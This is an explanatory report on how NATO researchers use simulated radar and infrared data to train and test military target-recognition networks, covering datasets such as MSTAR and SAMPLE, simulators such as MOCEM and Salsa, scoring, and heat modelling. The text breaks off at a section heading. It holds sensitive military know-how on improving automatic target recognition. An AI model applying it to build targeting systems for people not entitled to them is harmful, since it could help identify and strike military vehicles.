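# Simulation and synthetic data for training and verifying military machine learning across NATO

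## Why armed forces train and test learned components on simulated data

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in images, sort sonar echoes, propose plans and fly aircraft. A *learned component* is a part of a system, such as a target detector or flight controller, whose behaviour comes from machine learning. A computer adjusts the component using examples or the outcomes of its own trials, so engineers do not write its rules by hand. The examples should resemble what the component will meet in service, but military organisations seldom have enough of them. Researchers across NATO, the alliance of 32 European and North American states, therefore generate many of the examples by computer. These are called *synthetic data*, to distinguish them from *measured data*, which are recordings from a real sensor or exercise.

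### Why measured data are scarce

In December 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory held a two-day meeting on synthetic data with university specialists in computer vision. Rao, de Melo and Krim (2021) summarised the discussions in *Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* and named a shortage of representative data as the main bottleneck for military machine learning. Public datasets had too few scenes relevant to an army and too few kinds of sensor. Similar problems remained in 2024, when Heslinga, van de Sande and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a large defence branch, listed uncertain and incomplete data, complex scenarios and a shortage of historical and threat data among the obstacles.

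Data is scarce partly because its owners deliberately restrict access to it. An infrared picture of a warship reveals how visible the ship is, so its owner keeps it secret, often from allies too. *Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, the NATO Association of Canada's commentary on the 2025 annual report of NATO's research organisation, quotes the report's description of data sharing as "largely limited to individual Research Task Groups", the small multinational teams that do the joint research. The research organisation has set up a sharing hub in response. NATO also adopted an alliance-wide data strategy in February 2025, alongside plans for a common framework for access to data and models, but each member keeps control of what it owns.

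Other data do not exist. Test ranges cannot obtain an opponent's newest tank to measure, for example. Even a vehicle that researchers have recorded may later look different to a sensor if its crew welds a cage over the turret or hangs netting on the hull. Researchers face the same lack of data for rare weather and real battles.

Trials on friendly ranges help, but the number of combinations to record grows quickly. Covering ten vehicle types from every ten degrees around each one, at four viewing heights and in six kinds of ground and weather, already takes 8,640 recordings, with no repeats and no camouflage. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a paper on radar images of vehicles, gives the cost of collecting and labelling data as the reason for turning to simulation. Measured datasets end up with gaps. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic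 Data with Explainable AI* (2024) addresses one such gap in infrared images, where the measured training pictures don't show vehicles from certain angles.

Someone must then label the recordings by noting what each one shows and where. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introduction for diplomats published by the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this as a problem of organisation as much as of technology. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence staff in which 32 per cent of civilians and 13 per cent of active-duty personnel said their agency had systems to label data effectively. About two thirds of the active-duty respondents said that warfighters spent more time looking for the right data than using them. These figures are six years old and come from one country, but they suggest that some of the scarcity is due to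 how agencies manage their data, and that a simulator would be a poor remedy when an agency already owns the recordings but cannot find them.

### How researchers make synthetic data

Physics-based simulation uses equations to calculate what a sensor would record. For an infrared image, the program takes a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and calculates how sunlight, wind, the engine and the ground heat or cool each surface. It then calculates the radiation from those temperatures, reduces this to account for losses in the air, and adds the camera's blur and noise. Radar simulators calculate how radio waves bounce off the vehicle, and sonar simulators do the same for sound in water. A laboratory can therefore produce data on equipment that no friendly sensor has recorded, if enough is known about its shape and materials, which can be hard to find out for foreign equipment.

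Game-engine rendering sacrifices some physical accuracy for speed. A game engine, the software that draws a video game's scenes, can produce thousands of pictures of a vehicle in a wood, on a road or half behind a wall. It is best suited to simulating ordinary cameras, because its makers designed it to produce images that look good to people. The program places every object itself, so it can label each picture exactly without extra work. Physics-based simulation also has this advantage.

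Generative models draw on existing data instead of equations. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove artificial noise from many real pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a written description. The result may look convincing, but the method does not guarantee that a tank has the right number of road wheels, and a user who wants an exact outline of the tank has to obtain it some other way. Because of this difference, this report uses separate terms for the two kinds of synthetic data. *Simulated data* come from an explicit model of objects, sensor, surroundings or behaviour, and *generated data* come from a trained generative model.

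Deng uses loaded dice as an example of data made from knowledge alone. Anyone who knows the physics can compute how dice of different weights will fall without throwing them, but a generative model would need records of throws. In practice, laboratories mix the approaches. Rao and colleagues report a talk by the computer scientist Jessica Hodgins, whose group altered rendered scenes to give them the visual style of real ones. A component trained mostly on these altered scenes, with some real pictures added, did better than components trained only on real pictures or only on synthetic ones.

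Simulated data includes more than pictures. A simulator of air combat or of a land battle contains rules for how aircraft fly and how units move and fight. The learned component often trains without a fixed dataset, by acting inside the simulator, receiving a score for the outcome and adjusting itself over many thousands of attempts. This method is called reinforcement learning.

### Training, testing and the error they can share

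Engineers use synthetic data to train and test components. They train on it because it is plentiful, has exact labels and, as Rao and colleagues note, requires fewer permissions when people appear in the data. They test on it because a simulator can stage events that a range cannot, such as a mid-air collision, a missile launch, or the same ambush ten thousand times with small changes. Using the same simulator for both training and testing causes problems.

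Suppose an engineer trains a detector on 10,000 simulated infrared pictures of a certain armoured vehicle. The simulator's programmer assumed a running engine, so the engine deck is hot in every picture, and the detector learns to rely on the bright patch at the rear. It finds the vehicle in 96 of 100 new pictures from the same simulator. In the field, half the vehicles have stood all night with their engines off. The detector finds 48 of 50 warm vehicles but only 10 of 50 cold ones, so its true detection rate is 58 per cent.

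No number of additional pictures from that simulator would expose the fault. A larger test only gives a more precise estimate of *D*(sim), the detection rate in the simulator's world. The user needs *D*(real), the detection rate in the real world, and the difference, 0.96 − 0.58 = 0.38, depends on an assumption about engines that the training and test pictures share. A second simulator from another team would help only if that team had made a different assumption. A few dozen measured pictures of cold vehicles would expose the fault in an afternoon, so a test on measured data is much stronger evidence than a test on simulated data.

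The *sim-to-real gap* is this difference between simulation and reality, which appears as a loss of performance under real conditions. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some compare one component's score on simulated data with its score on measured data, as in the example. Others train two components, one on simulated data and one on measured data, test both on measured data, and report how much worse the first one scores. A component may do badly on one comparison and well on the other, particularly if the measured data are so hard that every component struggles with them.

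Machine-learning researchers use the term *domain adaptation* for training a component on data from one source and then applying it to related but different data, such as training it on simulated images and applying it to measured ones. In 2021 Rao and colleagues cited encouraging results, such as a robot that recognised human gestures better after training on a mixture of real and synthetic video. They also wrote that nobody had a systematic way to make synthetic data with any assurance that it would improve real-world performance. In 2024 Heslinga and colleagues still described the gap between synthetic and real data as an impediment. The benefit plausibly depends on the sensor, the target, the quality of the data and the training method, so success with gestures is weak evidence that synthetic data will help a component recognise tanks on radar.

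### Terms for judging a simulator

*Fidelity* means how closely a simulation matches reality in a stated respect. A model with every bolt in place but the wrong surface temperatures has high fidelity in shape and low fidelity in heat, and a plain box at the right temperature might serve an infrared detector better. Rao and colleagues doubted that a component's performance rises in step with how real its training images look to people, because the software may rely on different features from the ones people notice. Laboratories have therefore looked for numerical measures of the distance between datasets.

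*Simulation variation* is how many factors the engineer varies in the simulated data, and how widely. If the engineer in the example had switched the engine on in half the pictures and off in the rest, the detector could not have relied on the bright patch. Wide variation can make up for some lack of fidelity, but only for factors that somebody thought to vary.

*Verification* means checking that a system or model meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that it represents the real world well enough for its intended use. The faulty simulator could pass verification if its specification required a vehicle with a running engine, but it would fail validation when compared with measured pictures of parked vehicles. *Accreditation* is an official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. An authority might accredit the same program for training crews but refuse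 it for acceptance tests of a weapon.

*Test coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions in which the component has been tested. Four engine states, eight viewing directions and three distances make 96 conditions, so tests in 72 of them give 75 per cent coverage. Coverage does not measure how well the component performed in those 72, and it ignores any condition missing from the set. Even full coverage does not establish how many trials are needed to support a claim about reliability.

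### How to read the scores

*Automatic target recognition* (ATR) is software that finds or names military objects in sensor data. An ATR classifier names the object in a small image. A detector locates and names the objects in a whole scene, usually drawing a box around each. Both are mostly neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the correct label for each example and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more relevant set of examples. For instance, a laboratory may start with a network trained on civilian photographs, continue with simulated tanks and finish with its few measurements of real tanks.

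The simplest score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of objects that it names correctly. Accuracy can be misleading. If 95 of 100 test images show trucks, a program that labels every image "truck" scores 95 per cent. Careful papers also include a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each type of object for each other type.

Detectors need a score that takes location into account. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box sufficiently. The measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together, and a common minimum is 0.5. Two quantities follow:

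precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes drawn

recall = objects found ÷ all objects present

A detector that draws 12 boxes in a scene with 10 vehicles, and gets 8 right, has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.8. It also gives each box a confidence value. If the user accepts boxes of lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one type of object, and the mean over all types is the *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that depends on both correct labels and correct locations. An mAP of 0.8 does not mean that the detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles. Some papers also average over stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95, which lowers the score considerably, so two mAP values are comparable only if they use the same overlap rule and test images.

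A *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of real targets that set off an alarm against the share of harmless objects that do, with one point for each setting of the alarm threshold. A good curve climbs steeply near the left edge, while a diagonal line is no better than guessing. The area under the curve sums this up in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, but military users often care only about the left edge, where false alarms are rare. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means 100 false alarms in a search area with five vehicles and 10,000 harmless rocks and bushes. Some studies therefore count false alarms per image or per square kilometre instead.

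### Who does the research

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) coordinates joint defence research in the alliance. Its charter also tasks it with giving senior decision-makers evidence-based advice, according to a strategy that defence ministers endorsed in June 2025 (NATO, 2025). A board of senior national officials governs the STO. The Chief Scientist chairs the board and, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023), is also the senior science adviser to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body.

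Committees of national experts run the research programme. The NATO Modelling and Simulation Group (MSG) deals with simulators and their use. The Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) panel deals with radar, infrared and other sensors, so it also covers much of the work on target recognition. Each report's code starts with the abbreviation of the committee that sponsored it, as in MSG-179 and SET-318.

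A project begins with an idea that at least four nations support. According to NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), the committee must then agree unanimously, the board has up to two weeks to object, and a research task group works for at most three years. The nations pay for their own participants. One recent group, SET-322, compared methods for evaluating software that tracks moving objects and merges data from several sensors. CS Sopra Steria's *NATO SET 322 RTG concludes three years of collaborative research* reports that the group had specialists from 12 NATO countries and a leader from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and that it held its final meeting in March 2026.

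NATO STO had seven committees at the start of 2024, and its *2024 Highlights* announced an eighth, for early-stage technologies such as quantum devices, to begin work in 2025. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*, a blog post written with an AI assistant, gives the 2026 figures as nine committees and more than 450 activities. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* reports that a restructuring was under way in July 2026, when the French general Patrick Aufort took over the office that supports the programme.

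National laboratories and their partners in universities and industry do most of the experiments. TNO and the US Army Research Laboratory are typical in that each has its own staff, computers and recordings, and sends people to the task groups. The main exception is the STO's own Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in La Spezia, Italy, which works for paying customers and operates two research ships.

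The task groups' reports give governments non-binding advice. *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), a survey of a decade of STO work from the Chief Scientist's office, opens with a notice that the text is not the official position of NATO or any government. It also warns that the groups have no approved common vocabulary, so the same word can mean different things in different reports. Most of the work surveyed is "NATO Unclassified", which in practice means that readers from member or partner states need a login. A smaller part is open only to people with a demonstrated need to know.

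## Radar: recognising vehicles from simulated radar signatures

Engineers worked on recognising vehicles by radar long before neural networks became the main method. A NATO task group, SET-053, evaluated recognition algorithms on radar images. Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues (2008), in *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar Final Report of NATO RTO SET-053/RTG-29*, described the group's work as the first exchange of its kind among specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations.

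A neural network needs training images of every vehicle from every side. Measured radar images rarely provide this coverage, and the physics of radar makes the shortage worse than it would be for a camera.

### How a radar makes an image of a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a radar that moves while it records an image, usually on an aircraft or a satellite. The word "synthetic" refers to the antenna here and has nothing to do with synthetic data. A wide antenna separates neighbouring objects better than a narrow one. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a distance of 5 kilometres, an antenna one metre wide cannot separate objects less than about 150 metres apart. A SAR sends pulses from many points along its flight path and combines the echoes, as if a single very long antenna had received them. With 250 metres of flight, the smallest separation becomes

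wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × length of path) = 0.03 × 5,000 ÷ (2 × 250) = 0.3 metres.

Along the line of sight, the radar separates objects by how long their echoes take to return. A signal that sweeps over 500 megahertz again gives a resolution of about 0.3 metres, so a seven-metre tank hull covers about 23 cells of the image. Armed forces accept such coarse images because the radar works at night and through cloud.

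A tank appears in a SAR image as scattered bright points with a dark shadow behind them. Flat armour reflects radar like a mirror, so a metre-wide plate returns a strong echo only if it faces the radar to within about a degree. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as the side of the hull and the ground, return a strong echo over a much wider range of directions, as does an inside corner of three surfaces.

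Echoes from the same cell also interfere. Two equally strong echoes cancel if one reflecting point is 7.5 millimetres farther from the radar than the other, because the wave covers the extra distance twice and arrives half a wavelength late. If the points lie 30 centimetres apart across the line of sight, turning the vehicle by just 1.4 degrees produces that difference. A tank's image from one side therefore does not reliably predict its image from another, and rotating the turret or opening a hatch changes the image too.

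### From a 3D model to a signature

A vehicle's *signature* is the pattern that it produces in the radar image. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, describe how Salsa, a simulator from the French company Scalian, computes one. The program starts from a 3D model of the vehicle, made of small flat facets with a material assigned to each, and places it on a piece of ground. It sends a dense grid of rays at the model from the direction of the radar. Each ray bounces from facet to facet like light between mirrors. At the last facet, the program calculates the strength and phase of the wave that returns to the radar. It then adds up the contributions in each cell:

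cell value = Σ aₖ · exp(−4πi · rₖ ÷ λ)

Here aₖ is the strength of contribution k, rₖ is half its round-trip path length, λ is the wavelength and i is the square root of −1. The exponential term gives each contribution's phase, so contributions can cancel as well as add. Finally, the program blurs this ideal image and adds noise to imitate a particular radar.

Solving the equations for electromagnetic waves exactly would be more accurate, but it would take far too long for a training set of many thousands of images. Salsa also saves time by computing the rays from a single point in the middle of the flight path, whereas a real SAR sends hundreds or thousands of pulses along the way. It therefore misses effects that develop during the flight, such as a reflection that fades as the aircraft passes.

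### What measured images achieve on their own

Simulated training images can fairly be judged by comparing the accuracy of a network trained on them with that of one trained on measured images. Most research has relied on one set of measured images, the US dataset MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) from the 1990s. An airborne radar recorded fifteen targets from almost every direction. The usual test has ten classes, including the Soviet-designed T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, several wheeled carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. A network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar beam 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. By 2015, neural networks had reached about 95 per cent accuracy on this test.

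That figure overstates performance. The training and test images show the same individual vehicles with the same equipment, parked in the same places, so a network can learn to recognise the place instead of the vehicle. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, from Cranfield University in Britain, notes that some methods classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden. Partly for this reason, the Cranfield researchers recorded their own dataset, using model vehicles on a turntable.

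*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) measured how well a network recognises a different vehicle of the same type. MSTAR contains images of three individual T-72s, which differ in details such as side skirts. A network trained on measured images of one tank recognised it in 93 per cent of test images, but recognised the other two in only 72 per cent. For the BMP-2, the figure fell from 80 to 68 per cent. Only two classes allow this experiment, so the exact size of the drop may not carry over to other vehicles. Still, for a simulator whose 3D models are not based on the test vehicles, about 70 per cent is a more sensible comparison than 95.

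### SAMPLE: the simulated twin of a measured image

US researchers published SAMPLE in 2019 to study the sim-to-real gap with as few confounding factors as possible. It pairs each measured image, many of them from MSTAR, with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The public part has 1,345 pairs in ten classes. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the team started from detailed 3D models made during the MSTAR programme and compared them with photographs and notes from the measurements. They moved doors, hatches and equipment by hand until the models matched the photographs, checking parts as small as about 3 centimetres across because that is the radar's wavelength.

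Some differences remained between the simulated and measured images. The simulated ground was level and empty, whereas the real ground had slopes, rocks and plants. Real vehicles also have dents and dirt. When the team plotted the images by the features a neural network extracted from them, the simulated and measured images of a vehicle mostly fell into neighbouring but separate groups. A network trained only on simulated images did much worse on measured images than one trained on measured images. The hardest challenge the team set other researchers was to recognise vehicles in measured images after training on simulated data alone.

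Inkawhich and colleagues took up that challenge in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021) and reached about 95 per cent. A plain network scored 64 per cent. They raised this with techniques that all make it harder for a network to memorise peculiarities of the simulated images:

- Gaussian noise adds random speckle to each training image, so that exact pixel values become unreliable.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each step, which prevents it from depending on one feature.
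- Label smoothing replaces a label such as "certainly a T-72" with something like "90 per cent a T-72", which discourages overconfidence.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.
- A cosine loss changes the formula for the error, so that training aligns the direction of the network's list of scores with that of the correct label.
- Adversarial training calculates the small change to an image that would most mislead the network, makes that change and trains on the result.
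- Bagging averages the answers of several separately trained networks.

Noise and dropout together produced most of the improvement, reaching 88 per cent. Adding label smoothing raised this to 91 per cent, and bagging accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

### How far do matched 3D models flatter the result?

An army trying to recognise an opponent's vehicle will not have photographs of every hatch as it was when the radar image was taken. The SAMPLE team also shifted the measured images so that each target was in exactly the same position as in the matching simulated image. Camus and colleagues point out that nobody could do this in operational use, because finding the matching image requires knowing what the vehicle is.

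They repeated the test after putting the measured targets back in their original positions and adding images of other T-72s and BMP-2s, which the 3D models did not match. The 3D models behind three quarters of the simulated training data still matched the vehicles in the test. In a separate experiment, they applied the same techniques to their own simulated images, made with rougher 3D models, and tested the networks on MSTAR. The table gives the average accuracy on measured images.

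| Training technique | SAMPLE, original test | SAMPLE, harder test | Rougher models, MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 24% |
| Label smoothing | 77% | 40% | 24% |
| Mixup | 80% | 39% | 21% |
| Cosine loss | 76% | 38% | 22% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| Noise and dropout | 88% | 47% | 21% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91% | 48% | 20% |
| Noise, dropout, mixup | 90% | 49% | 21% |

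The best score on SAMPLE fell from 91 to 49 per cent after changes that any real use would involve. The ranking of the techniques also changed, and the combination that scored highest on the original test did slightly worse than no technique on the rougher models. An engineer who used SAMPLE to choose a training method would therefore have chosen badly. The problem was not visible during training, because all the networks learned their simulated images well.

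The 3D models explain only part of the drop, because the harder test also changed the position of the targets. The combination of adversarial training, noise and dropout scored almost 90 per cent on the original test and 47 per cent on the harder one. Shifting the simulated images at random during training, so that position no longer mattered much, raised the score on the harder test to 66 per cent. Position therefore explains at least 19 of the roughly 42 points lost, and the unfamiliar vehicles probably explain much of the rest.

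A comparison on five vehicle types also showed no consistent advantage from careful matching once the test included vehicles that nobody had modelled. With no special techniques and the same number of training images, a network trained on SAMPLE's carefully matched simulations scored 36 per cent on this harder test, while one trained on the rougher French simulations scored 43 per cent. With random shifts, the scores were 50 per cent for SAMPLE and 37 per cent for the French simulations. A cleaner experiment would keep everything else fixed and worsen the 3D models one step at a time, first by turning the turret, then by removing the fuel drums. The SAMPLE team proposed something similar as future work.

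### MOCEM: learning from the wrong vehicle

The rougher simulations came from MOCEM, a program that Scalian has developed for the French defence ministry for more than twenty years. MOCEM searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate a radar signature, such as plates and corners, and calculates the echo of each with a formula instead of tracing rays.

In their 2022 study, Camus and colleagues modelled each input according to how well an armed force would know it. They simulated the radar accurately because a force knows its own equipment. Since it knows the enemy's vehicles only roughly, they downloaded one 3D model per class from the internet. They did not try to reproduce the ground under the vehicle, which a force would not know in advance. Comparing the vehicle models with the few available photographs revealed many errors. The truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no rear bumper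 or winch. The bulldozer's blade was raised, although the real one had rested on the ground. A wooden log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle had the radar properties of metal.

The best technique from the SAMPLE work reached 27 per cent with these images. The researchers raised that to 75 per cent and removed their techniques one at a time to see what each contributed.

A plain network scored between 19 and 24 per cent, depending on how brightly the simulated ground reflected the radar. Randomly shifting the target raised the score to 26 per cent with a poorly chosen ground brightness and 43 per cent with a well-chosen one. Varying the simulation widely, an idea taken from robotics, then raised the score to 50 per cent. In each pass through the training set, the program drew new values for the radar's resolution, its noise and the brightness and texture of the ground. It also randomly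 deleted half of the vehicle's strongest bright points. The researchers therefore did not have to guess how bright the ground should be, and a bad guess could have lowered the score by 17 percentage points.

Adversarial training added another 16 points. It was also the most useful single technique in the earlier comparison on these images, perhaps because it penalises a network for relying on small details, which downloaded 3D models tend to get wrong. A larger network added 7 points. Averaging ten networks added about one point, as did averaging each network's answers over 20 shifted copies of the test image. These gains depend on the order in which the techniques were removed, so they only roughly indicate what each would achieve alone.

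Accuracy varied widely around the average from vehicle to vehicle. The final system recognised 96 per cent of the self-propelled howitzers but only 48 per cent of the BRDM-2 scout cars. It recognised 77 per cent of the T-72s and 80 per cent of the BMP-2s. For these two vehicles, training on varied simulations of an inexact model gave better results than training a network on measured images of one other vehicle of the same type. However, the network trained on measured images used none of the special techniques, and might have done as well if it had.

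### Results from 2025 and 2026

The same group has since raised its score on MSTAR to almost 88 per cent, still without any measured images in training. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used two simulators with identical 3D models, materials and training methods, so that any difference in results would come from the simulator. Networks trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6 per cent and those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4 per cent. Both programs use the same approximate physics and differ mainly in how they find reflections. MOCEM keeps only reflections from standard shapes, while Salsa adds up the reflections from everything the rays hit.

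Training on both sets of images gave 87.9 per cent. The researchers had expected the two simulators' errors to partly offset each other, and they consider the gain of 1.6 points significant. But in 2022 their repeated runs of one method ranged from 74.4 to 76.2 per cent, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The difference of nearly six points between the simulators is much less likely to be due to chance.

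Many of the remaining errors are understandable. The networks mistook 20 per cent of the T-72 images for the T-62, a tank of similar size and shape. If all main battle tanks count as one class, accuracy rises to 92 per cent. That may be enough for a commander who wants to know whether there are tanks behind a hill, but not for an intelligence analyst trying to identify a unit from its equipment.

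In August 2026 Camus and colleagues studied the effect of the ground under the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between the hull and the soil, and the soil's roughness changes the signal that returns to the radar. Salsa can produce 21,600 images, one for every half degree around each of ten vehicles at three viewing heights, in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. The 2022 dataset, which covered the same angles, took two computers two weeks. The researchers could therefore simulate the whole set repeatedly with different ground and train new networks each time.

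When the simulation left out radar bounces between vehicle and ground, accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9 per cent. Adding perfectly flat ground raised it to 79.4 per cent, while nine kinds of rough ground gave between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent, with moderately rough bare soil the best. Flat ground did worse than rough ground because it forms an ideal corner with the side of the vehicle, which reflects too strongly and too neatly. A random mixture of all nine rough grounds gave 86.5 per cent, about the same as the best single ground, and averaging five networks raised this to 87 per cent. The mixture is the more practical choice because nobody can know which ground is best before seeing the test results.

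The simulation's speed also made it possible to test how much detail it needs. Each ray represents a small patch of the incoming wave. Generating the dataset took seven hours with patches of one square millimetre and seven minutes with patches of one square centimetre, but accuracy was about the same, at around 85 per cent. It fell to 81.5 per cent with patches of ten square centimetres, and to 42 per cent when the patches were about 30 centimetres across and the rays missed much of the vehicle. Simulating a rough piece of ground helped more than using the smallest patches, raising accuracy by up to seven points.

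There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, as far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood in the same field, so testing on MSTAR cannot show whether a network still works on different ground. The researchers tested this on simulated images instead. Networks trained on a single ground lost 3.7 points on average when the ground changed, while networks trained on the mixture stayed at about 94 per cent. Second, these test images came from the same simulator and 3D models as the training images. The researchers altered them to imitate the differences between simulated and real images, which made the test harder but still not independent of the training data.

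The other reason is that the group has scored its methods on the same 3,203 images since 2022, and in the latest study it chose the density of the rays by its effect on that score. Some of the progress may therefore be adaptation to MSTAR. The best evidence against this is a trial that the 2025 paper mentions in its conclusion. The team trained networks for other vehicles and another radar without seeing the measured test images, and obtained similar results. This is the right kind of test, and publishing its figures would be more informative than improving the MSTAR score by another point.

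Other groups remain well below these scores when they train without measured images. Delhommé and colleagues reached almost 71 per cent on MSTAR in 2025 by using MOCEM images and randomly changing the bright points of the signature. The field also still relies on very few measurements. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025), a study from the Michigan Tech Research Institute, reports that earlier work focused on MSTAR and the SAMPLE family.

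### A few measured images, and vehicles outside the list

A laboratory with some measured images can use them for training as well as testing. Malmgren-Hansen, Kusk and colleagues (2017), in *Improving SAR Automatic Target Recognition Models with Transfer Learning from Simulated Data*, first trained a network on many simulated images and then fine-tuned it on a smaller measured set. Others made simulated images look measured with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Recognition then reached almost 95 per cent. However, the GAN needs measured examples to learn from, and Camus and two co-authors found in 2020 that it could not improve images of a class absent from its training data. It therefore does not help with vehicles that have no measured images, which are the ones that make simulation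 necessary.

Camus and colleagues would instead use scarce measurements to correct the simulator, for instance the size of a vehicle model or the reflectivity of a material, and to test the finished network, but not to train it. This seems right when there are only a few dozen measurements, because they would make little difference to a training set of 21,600 images.

All the accuracies above come from tests in which every vehicle belonged to a class the network had learned. A battlefield also contains tractors, buses and military vehicles outside those classes. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" output. It divides its confidence among its ten classes and reports the one with the largest share, so it may label a harvester as a T-62.

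The usual remedy is to reject any answer below a set confidence level. As with false alarms from rocks and bushes, even a small share of unlisted vehicles wrongly accepted can outnumber the real targets, and accuracy over ten classes does not measure this. Inkawhich and colleagues tested for it and found that their techniques also made networks trained on simulated images better at flagging unlisted vehicles.

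Camus and colleagues write that a training set should include objects that a network might confuse with the targets. Simulation is well suited to adding such objects, though published work has hardly used it for this. 3D models of lorries and farm machinery are easy to find, and at Salsa's speed, simulating a hundred of them from every direction would take little more than an hour. A network could then learn to distinguish targets from these objects, though not necessarily from objects missing from the training set.

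### The NATO reports of 2025

Three NATO task groups that reported in 2025 took different approaches to the same shortage of data. SET-283 examined generative models for radar recognition. These models learn from existing images, so they are of little help with a tank that nobody has measured or simulated.

SET-288 dealt with datasets that nations share, which may matter more for vehicle recognition than any new training technique. If one nation simulated the vehicles and another withheld the measured images until the test, they would have a blind trial like the one the French team ran, judged by a nation with no stake in the simulator. Shared datasets would also end the dependence on a single set of measurements of parked vehicles from the 1990s.

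SCI-326 worked with signals from emitters (radars and other transmitters that a receiver tries to identify by their signals) and had to simulate its own data. Emitters are harder to simulate than vehicles. Anyone can photograph a tank at a parade and build a passable 3D model from the pictures, but a radar's appearance reveals little about the signals it will transmit in a war.

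## Infrared: checking a heat simulator in the field and training detectors on its images

An infrared camera records the heat radiation that a scene emits, rather than sending out a signal as radar does. A tank's temperature changes throughout the day even when its shape does not, so an infrared simulator has to calculate how warm each part of the tank is before it can render the image.

Researchers test heat simulators either by comparing the simulated temperatures with thermometer readings or camera recordings, or by training a detector on the simulated images and testing it on real ones. The two methods can give different results. For example, a ship detector from Cranfield University worked on real images even though its designers had chosen the temperatures in its training images at random.

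Military infrared cameras mostly use two bands that pass through air fairly well. The midwave band covers wavelengths of about 3 to 5 micrometres and the longwave band about 8 to 14. Sunlight reflected from a vehicle adds noticeably to a midwave image but much less to a longwave one.

### From sunlight to a grey level

The simulator divides each surface into small patches and adds up the heat that enters and leaves each one. For a thin metal patch, the balance is

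C · dT/dt = α · S + ε · (R − σT⁴) + h · (T_air − T) + Q

The left side is the patch's heat capacity C times the rate at which its temperature T changes. On the right, the patch absorbs a share α of the sunlight S. It also receives heat radiation R from the sky and surroundings and emits its own, which grows with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin (σ is a physical constant). The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface absorbs and emits this radiation compared with a perfect emitter. The coefficient h sets how strongly moving air cools or warms the patch, and Q is the heat from the engine and neighbouring patches.

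MuSES, a program from the American company ThermoAnalytics, solves balances of this kind for whole scenes. *Improving MuSES EO/IR target and background scene simulation accuracy* (Packard, Datema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program first calculates which patches face each other and so exchange radiation, and how heat flows through the solid parts. It then moves forward in small time steps as the sun moves and the weather changes. All the US armed services use MuSES, as do foreign groups with American export approval.

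The time steps are necessary because metal warms and cools slowly. In a light wind, a steel armour plate 10 millimetres thick takes about 40 minutes to complete two thirds of its temperature change after the sunlight changes. A sheet one millimetre thick takes about four minutes, and a drum full of water takes hours. An infrared image taken at noon therefore depends on whether clouds covered the sun at half past eleven, and the simulation has to start many hours before the time of the image.

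Once the program has the temperatures, it calculates the radiation that reaches the camera:

L = τ · [ε · B(T) + (1 − ε) · L_reflected] + L_path

B(T) is the radiation from a perfect emitter at temperature T. A real surface emits a fraction ε of this and reflects some radiation from its surroundings. The air transmits only a fraction τ of the emitted and reflected radiation, and adds its own, L_path.

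Reflection can make a thermal camera's temperature readings wrong by several degrees. For example, a window at 27 °C with an emissivity of 0.85 might reflect a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. In the longwave band, the window would look about 6 °C colder than it is. Distance also reduces all temperature contrasts. If each kilometre of air transmits 80 per cent of the radiation, a difference of 10 °C looks like about 3 °C from 5 kilometres away. Humid air transmits less, particularly in the longwave band.

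Finally, the simulator adds the camera's blur and noise and converts the radiation into grey levels. An error at this stage can make the image wrong even when the temperatures are correct. For example, the simulated camera might show a 50 °C exhaust as mid-grey when the real one shows it as white.

### How far the weather shifts the answer

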